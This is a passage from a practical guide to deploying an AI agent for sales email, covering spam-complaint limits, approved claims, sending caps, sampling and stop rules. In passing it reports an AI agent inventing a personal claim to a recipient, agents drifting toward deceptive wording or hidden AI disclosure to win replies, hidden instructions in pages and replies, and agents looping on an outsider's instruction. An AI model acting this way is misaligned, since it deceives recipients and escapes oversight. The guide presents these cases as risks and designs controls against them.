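Mailbox providers can punish a sender much faster than a regulator can. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Yahoo's *Best practices* also sets a limit of 0.3%, and Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements* found that limit still in force in July 2026.

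If 1,500 emails arrive in a week, the company can receive up to four complaints and stay below 0.3%. A fifth would bring the rate to 0.33%, and even fewer complaints are allowed when the rate is calculated daily.

| Emails that reach an inbox | Complaints that keep the rate below 0.3% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 in a week | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 in a week, because the other 500 went to spam folders | 2 | 0 |
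| 300 in a day | 0 | 0 |

Google calculates the rate daily, so one spam report is enough to exceed the limit on an ordinary working day. The second row matters because the rate counts only messages that reached an inbox. According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a rate may look low because Gmail is already sending much of the mail to spam, where nobody reports it. A sudden fall to zero can therefore mean that more mail is going to spam.

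Google's rules cover only personal Gmail accounts, and its dashboard may show no data for a sender this small. The company therefore treats 0.3% as its own limit and counts what it can see, mainly angry replies, opt-outs and any complaints that providers pass on. It also leaves personal Gmail and Yahoo addresses off the list. Google's *Email sender guidelines* advise against buying addresses and against writing to people who did not sign up, so even a well-written cold email to a personal Gmail account goes against that advice.

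Complaints about sales emails can also stop the invoicing agent's emails from reaching customers, as Google warns that high spam rates hurt the delivery of every type of message a sender sends. The company should send its sales emails from a separate domain that still clearly shows its name, and start with a small number per day. This limits the damage, but as emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* argues about the Village, a technically clean set-up does not excuse sending email without consent.

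### One message from list to follow-up

Suppose the agent finds Lindner, a fictional chain of two restaurants that is about to open a third. Lindner is a limited company in a country that permits outreach email of this kind.

| Step | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The agent proposes companies; code removes forbidden ones; the sales manager approves the week's list | An invented address, a sole trader or an existing customer |
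| Research | The agent reads up to ten pages and saves the passage it wants to use | Old news, another firm called Lindner or hidden instructions |
| Draft | Code fills in approved text; the agent adds one sentence about Lindner | An invented claim |
| Sending | The mail server checks the recipient and adds the required notices | Too many emails at once, or one to somebody who has opted out |
| Reply | A model labels it; code or a person answers | An unauthorised promise |
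| Follow-up | Code, after at least seven days | Lindner has already replied by phone |

The agent may not guess an email address. Code checks that each address appears on a saved copy of the prospect's own contact page, which would have blocked most of the Village's 300 emails. The company also shouldn't let the agent harvest addresses in bulk, which the FTC lists among the practices that can bring criminal penalties.

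The company keeps a list of about 30 approved claims for the message text, each with a source and an expiry date. For example, the source for "We deliver six days a week" is the current delivery schedule. The agent chooses claims by number and code inserts the exact words, so the agent cannot change them. The agent writes one sentence itself, which may only state a fact about the prospect that appears in the saved passage, such as "I saw that you are opening a third restaurant in May." This sentence must not say anything about the sender. In the Village, Sonnet 4.5 falsely told one recipient that it had followed his channel "for years", which research into the recipient could not have disproved.

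A second model, different from the agent's, compares the sentence with the passage. If they don't match, the email goes out without the sentence. The agent handles each prospect in a separate task with no access to earlier emails, because the Village's agents tended to build on claims they had already made. Separating the tasks won't prevent every false claim, since some appeared in an agent's first email.

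The mail server adds the AI notice, the postal address, the source of the contact details and the opt-out link. The agent should not control these because it may find that emails without them get more replies. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* describes an email to Schneier from an agent, which complained that websites had blocked it along with bots that hide what they are, so every incentive favoured concealment. One commenter doubted that the writer was an agent, and Schneier agreed that it might not be, but the incentive exists in either case.

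### The four risks in sales email

**An unauthorised promise** is most likely when a prospect asks something the approved text doesn't cover. Lindner might write back, "Can you match €15 a crate?" and the agent might agree. The company would then first learn of the promise from an order at a price nobody had approved. To prevent this, the company lets the agent answer only with approved sentences. The policy engine holds any reply containing an amount, a percentage or a date that isn't in those sentences, and the sales manager answers the prospect herself.

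The company can estimate the rate of false claims before launch by putting the agent through the same release stages as the invoicing agent. If a person checks 300 drafts and finds no false claims, the true rate is probably below 1%. At 1%, the agent would still send 15 emails containing false claims a week, so somebody has to keep checking after launch.

**A connector that leaks the contact list** could copy each email to a stranger, as postmark-mcp did, but the mail server would refuse the extra recipient. A leak that doesn't use email is harder to detect. The company can plant a few invented prospects in its sales database, each with a mailbox it controls and a different address for each connector or supplier. If one of these mailboxes receives an advertisement from somebody else, the list has leaked, and the address shows which connector or supplier it leaked through. Detection may take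 weeks, so prevention matters more. Each connector receives only one record at a time, and the intermediary blocks it after 400 records in a day.

**Drift towards whatever gets replies** can look like success. Suppose the company tries two wordings on 750 prospects each.

| Wording | Replies | Of these, opt-outs | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain offer | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| B: "Last chance, Mr Lindner" | 30 | 18 | 12 |

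An agent that optimizes for reply rate would choose B, which gets 50% more replies. But B also produces more than three times as many opt-outs and fewer replies from potential buyers. A subject line beginning with "Re:" would probably attract replies too, but Google's guidelines forbid it unless the message is a real reply, and CAN-SPAM prohibits deceptive subject lines.

The first sign of this drift is a rise in opt-outs. If the company normally receives ten a week, it will rarely get more than 16 by chance, because the standard deviation is about √10, or 3.2. The agent's targets can also shift, for instance towards small family restaurants that answer every email politely, so the sales manager compares the mix of prospects with the previous month's. Only she may change the wording of the emails, and the agent never sees the reply rate.

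**Endless research** first shows up as an increase in pages read per prospect. The runtime ends the research after ten pages, one paid lookup or five minutes, and code then sends the approved text without a personal sentence. The weekly cap of €120 on lookups is a backup.

Two automated mailboxes can also keep answering each other. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents did this after an outsider told them to. If Lindner's mailbox answered instantly and the outreach agent replied once a minute, the agent would use up its limit of 50 emails an hour on Lindner alone. The first sign of such a loop is a second reply in the same conversation within minutes. To prevent it, the agent sends one automatic answer per conversation and none to messages marked as automatic, and a person handles the rest.

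### The routine

| Control | Rule | Applied by |
|---|---|---|
| Approved claims | Every statement about the company comes from the list; the sales manager checks sources and expiry dates monthly | Code |
| Do-not-contact list | Covers the whole company as soon as one person there opts out; checked again at the moment of sending | Mail server |
| Limits per recipient | One email and two follow-ups at least seven days apart, then nothing for a year | Mail server |
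| Limits on sending | 50 an hour and 400 a day, during working hours only | Mail server |
| Replies | Untrusted text: a model without tools labels each one as an opt-out, an automatic message, a simple question or other | Runtime |
| Samples | A person compares 50 random sent emails a week with their sources | Sales assistant |
| Stopping | See below | Mail server or any employee |

The do-not-contact list has to be kept outside the agent, because a queued follow-up could otherwise go out after somebody has objected. Google and Yahoo expect senders to act on opt-outs within two days, but a program can do it within a minute. An unclear "no thanks" counts as an opt-out. If a person asks the company to delete their data, the company should still keep their address on this list, or the agent may find and contact them again next month.

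The label on a reply determines only who handles it, so an instruction hidden in the reply can misdirect it but can't get data out of the company.

If 1% of emails contain a false claim, a weekly sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one, and four weeks of samples have an 87% chance. Reading the sample takes 100 minutes a week at two minutes per email. Approving the weekly list takes another hour, and about 20 replies need four minutes each from a person. The total is four hours a week, compared with 25 for reading every email before it goes out.

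The agent stops sending if any of these things happens:

- A sent email contains a false claim about the company or a promise nobody authorised.
- An email reaches somebody on the do-not-contact list.
- Two people complain on the same day, or five in a week.
- More than 16 people opt out in a week.
- Somebody publishes a complaint about the agent.

Some of these stops will be false alarms. If one recipient in 1,000 complains, two complaints will fall on the same day by chance about once every five weeks. The sales manager then reads both emails and can restart the agent within an hour if she finds nothing wrong.

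The routine is stricter than the invoicing agent's in several ways. The invoicing agent may write its own replies to customers, but the outreach agent may not, because a stranger has no contract or earlier invoice to check a wrong statement against. One false claim stops the outreach agent, but the company accepts an invoice error rate of 1% if none of the errors is serious. The outreach agent also has to refuse more recipients because, unlike an invoice, a sales email doesn't have to be sent to anyone.

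For the same reason, the company can be more relaxed about unfinished work. It doesn't need control totals to prove that every prospect got an email, or a clerk to take over when the agent is off. If the agent can't read a website, it can skip that prospect, whereas somebody must find out why a delivery has no invoice. A spending cap can stop the agent mid-task without leaving anything half-finished in the ledger. The sales manager can switch it off on suspicion alone, even on the last day of the month, and send the remaining emails the following week.
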